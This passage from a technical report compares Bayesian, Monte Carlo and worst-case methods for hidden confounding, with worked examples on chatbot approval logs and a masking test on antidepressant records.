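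Gustafson and Greenland recommend running this kind of check on each real analysis. The analyst keeps the prior, simulates data using true parameter values drawn from a somewhat different distribution, and sees how far coverage drops. Gustafson and Greenland applied the check to Steenland and Greenland's silica study, in which 109 of 4,626 workers died of lung cancer, compared with 68.1 expected. The interval for the relative risk was 1.31 to 1.91 with smoking ignored and 1.12 to 1.73 with priors on smoking. Across eight altered distributions of the true values, coverage stayed between 92.0% and 95.2%.

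That is reassuring, but the alterations were mild, and the priors came from unusually good data: smoking records for 199 workers, a national survey of 56,000 people and a large cohort study of smoking and lung cancer. A developer with a preference log would need comparable information about the raters, and would also have to decide which series of problems the average is taken over. A company that trains many reward models on similar logs has a natural series, and could measure the missing trait in a few of the logs to learn how the bias varies. A developer with only one log can only treat the prior as a statement of belief.

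### Impossible draws

The nine draws fit the log equally well, but the log rules out some other draws. For example, if δ is 0.8 and p₁ is 0.55, the approval rate of technical answers is 0.70 − 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.26 among users without the trait and 0.26 + 0.8 = 1.06 among users with it, an impossible rate. A Bayesian analysis gives such a draw no weight because no real population could have produced the log that way. A plain Monte Carlo analysis keeps the draw unless the analyst screens it out, and the corrected gap can still look plausible. With p₀ at 0.45, it is 0.15 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.07.

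Among users with the trait, the approval rate is 0.70 + δ(1 − p₁) for technical answers and 0.55 + δ(1 − p₀) for plain ones. Neither rate can exceed 1. If p₁ + p₀ = 1, as in the nine-draw example, adding these two limits gives δ ≤ 0.75. The analyst can therefore learn something from the log about a trait it does not record, which Gustafson and Greenland call indirect learning.

Keeping impossible draws can change the decision. Suppose an analyst who knows little about the bias lets δ and p₁ − p₀ each take any value between 0 and 1. About 41% of the draws are then impossible. If the analyst keeps them, the mean corrected gap is −0.10 and plain answers look better. If the analyst discards them, the mean is 0.02 and technical answers look slightly better.

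Screening the draws is easy to add. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a 2026 evaluation of software that reads head scans, used 50,000 draws to correct for errors in the radiologists' diagnoses, discarded draws that implied a negative number of patients, and reported the share it kept. A low share is a sign that the prior and the data fit together badly. In a small log, though, a draw that conflicts slightly with the observed approval rates may still be compatible with the true ones, so a hard cut-off is a little too strict.

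Another solution is to choose bias parameters that can never conflict with the log. In the coffee study, Gustafson and McCandless modelled the probability of U given both exposure and disease, then drew a value of U for every person. These probabilities are compatible with any table of exposure and disease, so no draw is impossible. However, the priors become harder to choose, because a developer would have to say how common expertise is among users who saw a technical answer and disliked it.

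### What the Bayesian version adds

Unlike a screened Monte Carlo analysis, a Bayesian analysis also has a prior on the effect itself, which reweights the draws that remain after screening. Suppose the developer believes that style seldom matters much, and expresses this as a normal prior on the true gap with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05. In a very large log, draws with corrected gaps near zero then get more weight than draws with gaps of 0.14 or −0.10, and the mean over the nine draws falls from 0.06 to 0.02. All nine still reproduce the log exactly, so the change comes entirely from the developer's belief about style.

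The review *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (2005) says that Monte Carlo results are approximately Bayesian if the analyst adds sampling error, the estimator is approximately efficient, and the data contain no information about the bias parameters. Gustafson and Greenland show that when these conditions fail, the analyst can convert the draws into posterior draws by reweighting them according to the full prior. Reweighting made almost no difference in the silica study.

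A posterior probability can make it seem that the data have tested an assumption they cannot test. In Gustafson's comparison of two models of the HIV survey, the untestable assumption was that missing results were unrelated to infection. The first model made this assumption, and the second allowed any relationship. With equal prior odds, the data favoured the first model by a factor of 3.73, which raised its probability to 79%. The factor depends only on how many results are missing. His prior for the first model treated every response rate as equally likely, while his prior for the second gave more weight to rates near one half. Only 36 of 787 results were missing, so the factor favoured the first model. If half had been missing, it would have been 0.67, favouring the second.

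The same caution applies to *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis*, which reports the probability that confounding is strong enough to explain away each of 11 published associations. It divides the observed risk ratio by a factor Γ to get the true one, and its main prior on log Γ is the positive half of a normal distribution with scale 0.5. The paper acknowledges that prior assumptions necessarily drive the inference. For the most robust association, the reported probability is about 0.4%, the same as under the prior alone. For the strongest association in a smoking study, the analysis raised the probability from 0.9% under the prior to about 3%.

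The paper's threshold is also too high. It uses the E-value, which is how strongly a confounder must be associated with both the exposure and the outcome to explain the result. But Γ is the combined distortion, and by the paper's own equation, a Γ equal to the observed risk ratio removes the effect. The most robust association has an E-value of 4.25, which corresponds to an observed risk ratio of about 2.4. The prior probability that Γ exceeds 2.4 is about 8%, not 0.4%.

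Better software has made the Bayesian version easier to use. *Stress-Testing Assumptions* (Oganisian, 2026) gives worked examples with code in Stan, a free language for Bayesian models. The program treats U like a missing value and samples it along with the other unknowns. With logged choices, if there is no hidden confounder, the analyst can usually ignore how people chose their actions and model only the outcomes. Once U is in the model, the analyst also needs a model of the behaviour policy, because the action taken is evidence about U.

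### Comparisons of the two versions

Studies that ran both a Monte Carlo sensitivity analysis and a full Bayesian analysis found that the two give similar answers when the prior contains mostly values that are plausible given the data. The studies disagree about how much to worry when it doesn't. MacLehose and Gustafson (2012), in *Is probabilistic bias analysis approximately Bayesian?*, used theory and a case-control study of birth defects to examine errors in recorded exposures. They found that the two methods could differ substantially, but mostly under unrealistic priors that were fairly easy to detect. In other cases the methods performed equally well.

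McCandless and Gustafson (2017) were less reassuring in *A comparison of Bayesian and Monte Carlo sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding*. They found that Bayes' theorem can rule out patterns of confounding that the data contradict. Monte Carlo sampling does not use that information, so its intervals can be too wide or too narrow. The type of bias may partly explain the different conclusions, because impossible draws about recording errors tend to produce negative counts, which are easy to notice, while an impossible draw about a confounder can produce a plausible-looking corrected gap, such as 0.07.

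The most detailed recent comparison concerns a selection effect rather than a hidden confounder. In *Accounting for bias due to outcome data missing not at random*, Kawabata, Major-Smith and colleagues (2024) began by asking whether a higher body mass index raised the risk of catching COVID-19. Only about 1% of participants in UK Biobank, a large health study, had been tested by May 2020, and people with symptoms were much more likely to be tested. Chatbot ratings have a similar gap, because most users never rate an answer and those who do may feel strongly about it.

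They simulated 1,000 datasets of 100,000 people for each scenario, with a very strong link between infection and testing. The 95% intervals from methods that ignored this link contained the truth only 7% to 48% of the time. They then ran both versions with three priors on the strength of the link. Two were centred on the true value, with variances of 1 and 4, and the third was centred on zero with a variance of 100.

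With the two accurate priors, both the Monte Carlo and Bayesian versions removed nearly all the bias. The Monte Carlo intervals tended to cover the true value more than 95% of the time, while coverage for the Bayesian intervals was somewhat below 95% in some cases. With the vague prior, the Monte Carlo estimates were about as biased as those from methods that ignored the problem, and their intervals reached 95% coverage only because they were wide. The Bayesian version with the same prior removed at least half the bias of an analysis restricted to people with complete data. Its average estimate of the bias parameter moved from zero under the prior to 8.83 in one scenario and 6.36 in the other, when the true value was 7.85.

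The Bayesian version took about six days per dataset, compared with two for Monte Carlo, and it failed on more than 70 of the 1,000 datasets. Kawabata and colleagues recommend it when little is known about the bias parameters and consider Monte Carlo a good substitute otherwise. But the two versions used different models of the missing data, so some of the difference between them may come from those models and not from Bayes' theorem. Two of the priors were also centred on the true values, which gave both versions information that a real analyst would not have.

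### Information from the shape of the model

It is unclear how the data could contain enough information about missing results for the Bayesian version to succeed with the vague prior. Kawabata and colleagues think the Bayesian version ruled out values that conflicted with the data. But a model's functional form, the mathematical shape the analyst assumes for the relationships, can also supply information, and what looks like evidence from the data is then only as reliable as that assumption.

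*Flexible sensitivity analysis for observational studies without observable implications* (Franks, D'Amour and Feller, 2018) gives an example. The outcome is a continuous score, and the analyst assumes that it is normally distributed within each group defined by a yes-or-no confounder U. The scores of people who received the same treatment are then a mixture of two normal distributions. In the paper's simulation, U shifts the score by five standard deviations, so a plot of the scores has two separate humps. The distance between the humps gives U's effect on the outcome, and their relative sizes in each treatment group give U's link with treatment. Under the normality assumption, the data therefore appear to determine both bias parameters, even though the analyst never observed U.

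Multiple humps in the scores are useful evidence of confounding if the analyst knows that scores are normal within each group. Otherwise the humps could have many causes, including a rating scale that people use mostly at its ends. A single hump does not rule out confounding, since a continuous confounder could leave no visible trace. When Franks and colleagues tried different values of the bias parameters, most of them fitted the observed scores badly, so the exercise tested the model's shape instead of the possible effects of confounding. They add that an analyst who refits the model for each setting could pick the most convenient fit and present it as the main result.

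The problem is smaller for a yes-or-no outcome, because its distribution is a single approval rate, with no humps. Franks and colleagues note that a model used in a study of bail decisions largely avoids the problem for this reason, and because its bias parameters vary smoothly with the recorded variables. But assumptions about recorded variables can bring the problem back. Suppose the approval gap between technical and plain answers is 0.15 for medical questions and 0.05 for cooking questions, and a survey of raters puts p₁ − p₀ at 0.3 and 0.1. If the developer assumes that neither the effect of style nor the effect of expertise differs between topics, the two gaps give two equations in two unknowns, and the solution is δ = 0.5 with no effect of style. The log would be identical if expertise had no effect and technical style raised approval by 0.15 on medical questions and 0.05 on cooking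 questions, so only the developer's assumption rules out that explanation.

Franks and colleagues separate the part of the model that the data can check from the part they cannot, a distinction that the review *Bayesian Causal Inference* (2022) also stresses. The analyst first fits the observed outcomes with any model that works well. A separate bias parameter then describes how people who received the other treatment would have differed. For approval rates, this parameter multiplies the odds. Of the users who received technical answers, 70% approved, giving odds of 2.33. Suppose that users who would approve of a technical answer have half the odds of being shown a plain one, compared with users who would not. Among the users who were shown plain answers, the odds of approving a technical one are then 1.17, or 54%. Changing the factor of one half does not change how well the model fits the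 log.

This also saves computing time. A developer could train one model to predict approval and then adjust its predictions for each draw, instead of retraining it with a different simulated U each time. But the bias parameter no longer describes a recognisable trait. A developer can ask raters how much they know about medicine, but has no similar way to find out how users would have judged answers they never saw. Franks and colleagues accept that a model with an explicit U may be better when analysts know a lot about U.

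## Worst-case bounds as the alternative

Intervals from sampled priors are not bounds, so a developer who wants a guarantee needs another method. In a worst-case method, the analyst sets a single limit on how strongly the hidden confounder can affect the choice of action, then calculates the lowest and highest results that any confounder within the limit could produce. If the limit holds, the true result lies between the two, apart from sampling error. Cornfield's argument about smoking was an early version of this reasoning.

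### The marginal sensitivity model

Much of the work on policies uses a limit that the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, the marginal sensitivity model. Let e(x) be the probability of an action given the recorded variables x, which anyone can estimate from the log. Let e(x, u) be the probability given the hidden confounder u as well. The model assumes that

1/Λ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ

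Knowing u changes the odds of the action by at most a factor of Λ. If Λ = 1, there is no hidden confounding, and if Λ is infinite, there is no limit on it.

In the approval example, 70% of technical answers and 55% of plain ones won approval. If users saw each style half the time, the odds of a technical answer are 1. With Λ = 2, the odds for any particular kind of user lie between 1/2 and 2, so the true probability of a technical answer lies between 1/3 and 2/3.

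To estimate how all users would judge technical answers, the analyst lets each user who saw one stand in for some who didn't. A user who had probability e of seeing a technical answer represents 1/e users, a number called the inverse weight. The weight calculated from the recorded variables is 2 for everyone, but at Λ = 2 the true weights can be anywhere from 1.5 to 3. More generally, *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) shows that if the calculated weight is W, the true weight can be anywhere from 1 + (W − 1)/Λ to 1 + Λ(W − 1).

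Suppose 100 users saw technical answers and 30 of them disapproved. Together the 100 must represent 200 users. Approval is lowest if the 30 have the largest weight, 3, and represent 90 users. The 70 who approved then represent the other 110, or 55%. Approval is highest if the 30 have the smallest weight, 1.5, and represent 45 users, which leaves 155, or 77.5%. The same arithmetic for plain answers gives 41.25% to 66.25%. The gap in approval, technical minus plain, therefore lies between 0.55 − 0.6625, about −0.11, and 0.775 − 0.4125, about 0.36.

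| Λ | True probability of a technical answer | Lowest gap | Highest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 | 40% to 60% | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | −0.11 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 25% to 75% | −0.23 | 0.43 |

Technical answers are certain to be better only if Λ is below 1.5. With no limit on Λ, the gap could be anywhere from −0.425 to 0.575. That interval is one unit wide. Intervals of this kind always include zero, so without a limit we can never tell from the log which style is better.

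The ranges widen when an action is rare. If only 5% of answers were technical, each user who saw one would represent 20 users based on the logged frequencies, but anywhere from 10.5 to 39 at Λ = 2. Average approval of technical answers could be between 41.5% and 84%. Because a log contains so few of the possible responses, a developer would have to apply the method to broad styles of answer.

### The confounder behind the worst case

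Only an extreme confounder produces a gap of −0.11. Half the users would have to approve of every answer they see, in either style, and get technical answers two-thirds of the time. The other half would get technical answers one-third of the time and approve of 10% of them, compared with 32.5% of plain ones. The log would still show the same approval rates:

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.10 = 0.70 and 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.325 = 0.55

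The marginal sensitivity model allows this because it limits only the confounder's link with the action, not its effect on approval. In the nine-draw example, the hidden trait never raised approval by more than 50 percentage points, but this confounder raises approval of technical answers by 90. If the analyst also assumed that the trait raises approval of both styles equally, by at most 50 points, the lowest gap at Λ = 2 would be about −0.02.

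Three of the nine draws fall outside the limit of Λ = 2. When p₁ − p₀ is 0.5, users with the trait get technical answers 75% of the time, or at odds of 3, which requires Λ = 3. The other six draws are within the limit, and their gaps run from 0 to 0.14. The worst-case range is much wider because it includes confounders that the developer's prior ruled out.

### Learning a policy against the worst case

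Kallus and Zhou used these ranges to choose a policy. The developer names a baseline policy, usually current practice, and searches for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over it. The search alternates between finding the weights, within the limits, that make the current candidate look worst and adjusting the candidate to do better under those weights.

Suppose half the questions in the approval log are medical and half are about cooking, and for both topics users saw technical answers half the time and plain answers the other half. For medical questions, 80% of technical answers and 40% of plain ones won approval. For cooking, the figures were 60% and 70%. At Λ = 2, technical answers to medical questions would win at least 70% approval if all users saw them, and plain ones at most 55%. If the baseline gives everyone plain answers, the learned policy switches to technical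 answers only for medical questions, and overall approval rises by at least 7.5 percentage points.

If the baseline is to give everyone technical answers, the learned policy changes nothing. Plain answers to cooking questions are 10 points ahead in the log, but switching to them could lower approval by as much as 15 points. The same log and the same Λ therefore lead to different policies for cooking, depending on what the developer does now. That is reasonable if changing current practice carries its own risk, as in medicine, but a developer building a new chatbot may have no current practice to protect.

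Kallus and Zhou prove that if the limit holds, the learned policy is no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks with the square root of the size of the log. The proof covers every policy in the allowed class at once, so it also applies to the one that scores best. But the error also grows with the flexibility of the class and with 1/ν, where ν is the smallest true probability of any action. A language model can represent a very large range of policies, and if each possible response counts as an action, ν is practically zero, so the error would be too large for the guarantee to be useful.

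Kallus and Zhou also offer a less pessimistic version for cases where hidden confounding affects only some people. It limits how far the weights can move on average, as well as how far each one can move. In the approval example, limiting the average movement to 30% of the maximum would raise the lowest gap at Λ = 2 from −0.11 to 0. But the developer must then justify that percentage as well as Λ.

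### Sharper bounds

A bound is sharp if no narrower one is valid under the same assumptions. Kallus and Zhou's bounds are not sharp, because their calculation fixes only the relative sizes of the weights. At Λ = 2, the 70 users who approved of technical answers can each have a weight of 3, and the 30 who disapproved can each have a weight of 1.5. Those 100 users would represent 255 users instead of 200, and the highest possible approval would be 82% instead of 77.5%. The gap between the styles would range from −0.17 to 0.44.

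Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, use a formula for the sharp bound. When higher outcomes are better, it is equivalent to

lowest average = α × (ordinary average) + (1 − α) × (average of the worst 1/(1 + Λ) of outcomes)

where α = e(x) + (1 − e(x))/Λ. For technical answers at Λ = 2, α is 0.75. The worst third of their judgements contains all the disapprovals and a few approvals, and its average is 0.10. The formula gives 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.55, as before. With a formula, the computer no longer has to search for the worst weights at each step, a search that Hess and colleagues describe as unstable. They also correct the estimate for errors in the fitted models behind it, which gives it the lowest possible variance among unbiased estimates.

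In their simulation, a yes-or-no confounder affected a choice between two treatments. This table gives the improvement over choosing at random, with each worst-case method using the true Λ:

| True Λ | Standard method that ignores confounding | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

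With weak confounding, caution reduced performance and the standard method did best. From Λ = 4 upward, the sharp method was clearly better. However, the simulation favoured worst-case methods because its confounder always shifted the odds by the full factor Λ in one direction or the other.

Hess and colleagues also used data from the International Stroke Trial, which randomly assigned patients to aspirin, heparin, both or neither. They created confounding by deleting 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure, then removing blood pressure from the data. If the four groups were about the same size, this changes the odds of a treatment by a factor of roughly 2. Yet their method chose the best policy at Λ = 24. Λ seems to have worked partly as a general caution setting, so the value that gives the best policy may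 be a poor estimate of the confounding. Without the trial, they could not have known that 24 was a good choice.

Some of the difference between the two methods comes from their aims. Kallus and Zhou maximise the worst-case improvement over a baseline, so their policy returns to the baseline as Λ grows. Hess and colleagues maximise the worst-case value. In the original approval example at Λ = 2, technical answers have a worst-case approval of 55% and plain ones 41%, so a developer maximising worst-case value would choose technical answers. A developer maximising worst-case improvement over a baseline of plain answers would keep the plain answers, since switching could lower approval by 11 points. Hess and colleagues call the two aims equivalent, but this is true only for their looser bound on improvement, which assumes the worst for the new policy and the best for the baseline even when the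 two are identical.

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives sharp formulas for both aims when there are two actions, and its method works with standard machine-learning software. The paper applies the method to data on a US job-training programme and on Head Start, a preschool programme for poor families. A method that ignored hidden confounding would have trained nearly all the job seekers and enrolled none of the children. The robust method selected job seekers with more education and low previous earnings. But guarding against the worst case can also mean intervening more, as in Head Start, where the robust method gave priority to children with low family incomes and less educated mothers.

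### Sequences of decisions

Hidden confounding is harder to bound when a policy makes several decisions in a row, as a chatbot does in a long conversation. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) show why with a small example in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*. Half of all cases have a hidden trait. The outcome is good if the trait is present and bad if it is absent, regardless of the actions taken. At each step, the person whose choices are logged picks action 1 or action 0, and is somewhat more likely to pick action 1 if the trait is present.

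Their limit, Γ, differs slightly from Λ. It limits how much the odds of an action can differ between any two values of the confounder, instead of between one value and the average. With Γ = 2, people with the trait choose action 1 about 59% of the time and people without it 41%. After one decision, 59% of those who chose action 1 have a good outcome. But after ten decisions, people with the trait are Γ⁵ = 32 times as likely as the others to have chosen action 1 every time. A standard method would estimate a 97% chance of a good outcome from always choosing action 1, and 3% from always choosing action 0, although the actions have no effect.

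Namkoong and colleagues therefore study cases in which the confounder directly affects only one decision. Their main example simulates patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor decides whether to give antibiotics on arrival, based partly on illnesses missing from the record, and the care team then follows standard rules for up to four more steps. The true level of confounding was Γ = 5, and their bounds showed that giving antibiotics was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. A cruder bound for the same single confounded decision showed this only up to Γ = 1.75, because it let all the weights move in the harmful direction at once without constraining their average.

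Namkoong and colleagues did a similar comparison with a simulator of speech therapy for autistic children, based on a real randomised trial. The log had no hidden confounding, and a policy that adjusted treatment after 12 weeks was better than a fixed one. They could confirm this up to Γ = 2.78 with the careful bound, but only up to 1.32 with the crude one. The two comparisons show the benefit of a tighter calculation when one decision is confounded, but not how much wider the bounds would be if every decision were. They say that extending their method to even a few confounded decisions would need new techniques.

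Fitted-Q iteration is a standard way to learn from logged sequences. It works backward from the last step and estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterward. *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) addresses confounding at every step by replacing the average future reward with its lowest possible average, using the formula with the worst 1/(1 + Λ) of outcomes.

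Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds 90% of the time in the log. If people took the logged action half the time and Λ = 2, the worst-case success rate for one step is 85%. Over ten steps, the success rate is 35% according to the log and 20% in the worst case. This drop is much smaller than the error in the ten-decision example above because Bruns-Smith and Zhou assume that the confounder is memoryless, meaning that, given the recorded state, its value at one step does not depend on its earlier values or on past actions.

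That assumption fits a confounder such as a momentary distraction, but not a user's expertise, which lasts for the whole conversation. Analysts can partly check the assumption, because it implies that the next recorded state depends only on the current state and action. Kallus and Zhou write in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* that without it, the analyst may have to be "exponentially conservative". Bruns-Smith and Zhou's bounds are also tight only when there are two possible actions. With more, they remain valid but can be wider than necessary.

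### Choosing Λ

The invented log of experts and lay users at the start of the report shows how much the bounds depend on Λ. Technical answers won 75% of the time against plain ones, although the true rate was 35%. Pairs of a technical and a plain answer made up 10% of all comparisons, at odds of 1 to 9, but 90% of the experts' comparisons, at odds of 9 to 1, so the true Λ is 81. A developer who guessed that Λ was 2 would calculate a win rate between 52.5% and 86%, and would wrongly conclude that technical answers were certain to win more than half the time. Namkoong and colleagues warn that users of such methods may be overconfident for this reason.

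With the correct Λ of 81, the range is 8% to 97%, which is valid but almost useless. With Λ = 3, which is far too low, the range is 30% to 90% and still contains the true rate. This happens because the method assumes that the hidden trait has the most damaging possible effect on people's judgements, while expertise has a much weaker effect. An extreme assumption about the outcome can therefore make up for a mistaken assumption about the action, but the developer cannot know whether it has.

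Analysts often choose Λ by comparison with recorded variables. Bruns-Smith and Zhou give the example of a medical study in which smoking has an effective Λ of 1.5. An analyst who doubts that any missing variable could be twice as important might then set Λ to 3. Jin and colleagues leave out each recorded variable in turn and measure how much the estimated odds of treatment change. As with priors, these comparisons work only if the missing variables resemble the recorded ones.

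Jin and colleagues had better evidence for the job-training data, because the programme had randomly decided who was eligible, although not everyone eligible took part. This gave them separate bounds on the effect of training, and they chose the smallest Λ at which the worst-case lower bound was no higher than the lower bound from the random assignment. A chatbot developer could do something similar by randomly assigning the style of answer for a small share of users. That would show how large Λ must be for those users' prompts, but not whether the same value holds for other topics.

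### Implausible confounders or unsupported priors

Critics of worst-case methods object that the worst case may never occur. Dhawan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sensitivity of Causal Inference Estimators under Evidence-Based Priors*, illustrate this with a study that compared the effects of two diabetes drugs on weight using Reddit posts. They asked what change in the mix of patients would reverse the study's conclusion. The smallest such change required many patients with high body weight and low HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, but in a US national health survey, patients with low HbA1c mostly had low weight. This example concerns a selection effect, but the objection also applies to the confounder behind the gap of −0.11, under which half the users approve of everything.

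Dhawan and colleagues propose the Bayesian Sensitivity Value as an alternative to the worst-case value. Both use a distance D, which measures how far an assumption departs from the one the study made. The worst-case method finds the smallest departure that reverses the conclusion and reports exp(−D), so a value near 1 means that a tiny departure is enough. The Bayesian method draws departures from a prior until 5,000 of them reverse the conclusion, then reports the average of exp(−D) over those 5,000. In simulations with up to eight patient characteristics, the worst-case value approached 1 for every group of characteristics as the groups grew larger, while the Bayesian value still distinguished between the groups.

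An average over the prior can never exceed the worst case, so the new measure is always at least as reassuring, which can mislead. For shifts in patients' body weight, the worst-case value was 0.52 and the Bayesian value, with a prior based on other patient data, was only 0.14. But 99% of the draws from that prior reversed the conclusion. The Bayesian value was low because the draws were far from the study's own patients, and larger departures give lower values, indicating low sensitivity, even when they are likely. Dhawan and colleagues recommend reporting the probability of reversal alongside the measure.

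For hidden confounding, the worst-case values in the diabetes study were 0.98 or 0.99, and the Bayesian values were between 0.56 and 0.61. Between 31% and 42% of the draws reversed the conclusion. The Bayesian figures have much weaker support than those for the mix of patients, because no survey records how people would have responded to a treatment they did not get. Dhawan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not build a prior for hidden confounding from data, so they chose a normal distribution centred on no confounding and cut off at zero. The prior is therefore weakest for hidden confounding, which is the assumption a developer with a preference log most needs to examine.

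Worst-case methods avoid such a prior, but they still rely on a judgement about Λ. In the approval example, a developer who is sure that Λ is below 1.5 should give technical answers, but one who is sure only that it is below 2 cannot tell which style is better.

The developer could put a prior on Λ instead of choosing one value. Someone who is 70% sure that Λ is below 1.5 can say with at least 70% probability that technical answers are better. That figure comes directly from the prior, so a colleague who is only 30% sure would report at least 30% from the same log. A prior on Λ still requires less of the developer than separate priors on δ, p₁ and p₀, because it makes no assumption about how the hidden trait affects approval. However, it gives only a minimum probability that technical answers are better, and no estimate of how much better they are.

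## Tests in which the confounder is known

Researchers cannot tell from an ordinary log whether a correction for hidden confounding worked, because the log does not contain the right answer. Instead, they simulate data from their own equations or run a masking test, in which they remove a recorded variable from real data, apply the method, and compare the result with an analysis that uses the variable. The most complete tests on policies concern antidepressants, bail and intensive care, and none of them involves a reward model.

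### Correcting a rule from the last step backward

Rose and colleagues study treatment rules with several stages. At each stage a doctor looks at the patient's history and chooses treatment 1 or treatment 0, and the outcome Y comes at the end. For each stage they estimate the gain from treatment 1, which is how much it raises the expected outcome compared with treatment 0 if every later choice is the best one. The best rule gives treatment 1 whenever the gain is positive. With two recorded characteristics, they write the gain as

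gain = ψ₀ + ψ₁x₁ + ψ₂x₂

The estimates of the ψ coefficients come from a weighted regression of the outcome on the characteristics, the treatment, and the products of the treatment and the characteristics. If the formula for the gain is right, the estimates are reliable as long as either the rest of the outcome model or the model of how doctors chose treatments is also right, but a hidden confounder makes both wrong.

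If the confounder adds βU to the outcome under either treatment, omitting it shifts each ψ by the coefficient that the same regression would give with βU as the outcome instead of Y. The analyst doesn't observe U, so they model its mean given the history and the treatment, and put priors on β and the model's parameters. In each Monte Carlo draw, they fill in U from this model, run the regression with βU as the outcome, and subtract the resulting bias from the estimate of each ψ.

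With several stages, the correction has to start at the last one. The gain at an earlier stage assumes that the patient will get the best treatment later, but many patients in the log did not. The analyst therefore adds back what each patient lost:

adjusted outcome = Y + (gain from the best last-stage treatment) − (gain from the one actually given)

The gain from treatment 0 is zero by definition. If treatment 1 would have raised a patient's outcome by 3 points but the doctor withheld it, the method adds 3 points to the recorded outcome. If the doctor gave it, the outcome stays the same. The regression for the previous stage then uses the adjusted outcomes.

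Any bias in the last-stage gains passes into the adjusted outcomes and then into the earlier stage, which has its own confounding. Rose and colleagues therefore correct the last stage first, use the corrected gains to adjust the outcomes, and repeat the process for each earlier stage, back to the first.

The same bias formula works at every stage only if the confounder U is fixed from the start and is unrelated to anything recorded later, given the earlier history and treatment. The second condition would often fail in chatbot conversations, because a user's second message can reveal expertise that the first did not.

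### Simulated patients

In the one-stage simulation, each one-unit increase in the confounder U raises the outcome by 2 and makes treatment more likely. The true gain from treatment is −1 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. Rose and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 patients and used 500 draws for each dataset. They tried four sets of normal priors, with a variance of either 0.1 (narrow) or 0.5 (wide), centred either on the true values or 0.1 above them.

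| Analysis | Patients given the best treatment | Coverage of ψ₀ by 95% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring U | 52.8% | 0% | 0.36 |
| Narrow priors, centred | 95.6% | 100% | 2.63 |
| Wide priors, centred | 95.3% | 100% | 6.21 |
| Narrow priors, off by 0.1 | 95.9% | 100% | 2.76 |
| Wide priors, off by 0.1 | 95.8% | 100% | 6.50 |

The correction clearly worked. Without it, the estimate of ψ₀ was about 0.1 instead of −1, and the rule treated more than half the patients. But the simulation's equations imply that treatment helps only about 8% of patients, so the corrected rule, which was right for 95%, is a modest improvement on treating nobody, which would have been right for 92%.

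The 100% coverage is also less impressive than it looks, because it followed from the design of the tests. An interval based on a prior is meant to reach 95% coverage only on average, across true values drawn from that prior. Here the true values never varied, and the priors were always centred on or very close to them. With the narrow, centred priors, the corrected estimate was typically off by about 0.13, while the interval extended about 1.3 to either side.

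The intervals were also too wide to settle the choice of treatment for many patients. For a patient with average characteristics, an interval of width 2.6 around −1 runs from −2.3 to 0.3, so treatment could be harmful or slightly helpful. With the wide priors, the interval is more than twice as wide.

The off-centre priors were shifted by only 0.1, about a third of the narrow prior's standard deviation and a seventh of the wide one's. With the narrow priors, this shift still doubled the typical error in ψ₀, from 0.125 to 0.259. The share of patients given the best treatment did not fall, because the error made the rule treat too few people, and few people benefit from treatment in this simulation.

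A second simulation had two stages. Ignoring U gave the best treatment 81.4% of the time at the first stage and 70.2% at the second. With narrow, centred priors, these figures rose to 95.1% and 93.7%. The intervals for ψ₀ were between 4.2 and 7.9 wide at the first stage and between 2.6 and 6.5 at the second. The first-stage coefficients on the patient's characteristics had no noticeable bias to begin with, but their intervals still widened from about 0.4 or 0.5 to between 2.4 and 3.1, because uncertainty about the second decision carried over to the first. None of these simulations has more than two stages, whereas a chatbot conversation can have dozens of turns.

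### Antidepressant records with obesity hidden

Rose and colleagues then ran a masking test on records from Kaiser Permanente Washington, a US health system that treated 82,691 patients for depression between 2008 and 2018. They used the patients with complete data on obesity and depression scores. The rule assigns each patient either an SSRI, the most common class of antidepressant, or a drug from another class. The outcome is the patient's symptom score after a year, measured on a 24-point scale with the sign reversed so that higher is better.

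Obesity could plausibly confound this comparison. It raises the risk of depression, and guidelines tell doctors to consider a patient's weight because some antidepressants cause more weight gain than others. These are the estimates of ψ₀, the main coefficient in the rule:

| Analysis | ψ₀ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity included | 1.59 | −0.53 to 3.72 |
| Obesity hidden, no correction | 1.39 | −0.74 to 3.52 |
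| Obesity hidden, corrected | 1.54 | −0.95 to 4.17 |

The correction recovered three-quarters of the difference, but the difference was only 0.20, and the intervals are more than 4 wide. The rule favours SSRIs less as baseline symptoms get worse, by 0.12 for each point on the scale. A change of 0.20 therefore moves the cut-off between the two kinds of drug by less than two points, so even a poor correction could not have done much harm here.

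The main weakness is that Rose and colleagues took their priors from models fitted with obesity included. They centred the priors on those estimates, with standard deviations of 0.05 or 0.1, so the information they had removed from the data came back through the priors. The test confirms that the method turns the right inputs into roughly the right output, and it would have exposed an error in the algebra or the code, but it does not show whether an analyst who had never seen the obesity data would have chosen similar priors.

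Another weakness is that the benchmark, 1.59, is itself an estimate from non-randomised records. If doctors also considered something that nobody recorded, all three estimates could be wrong.

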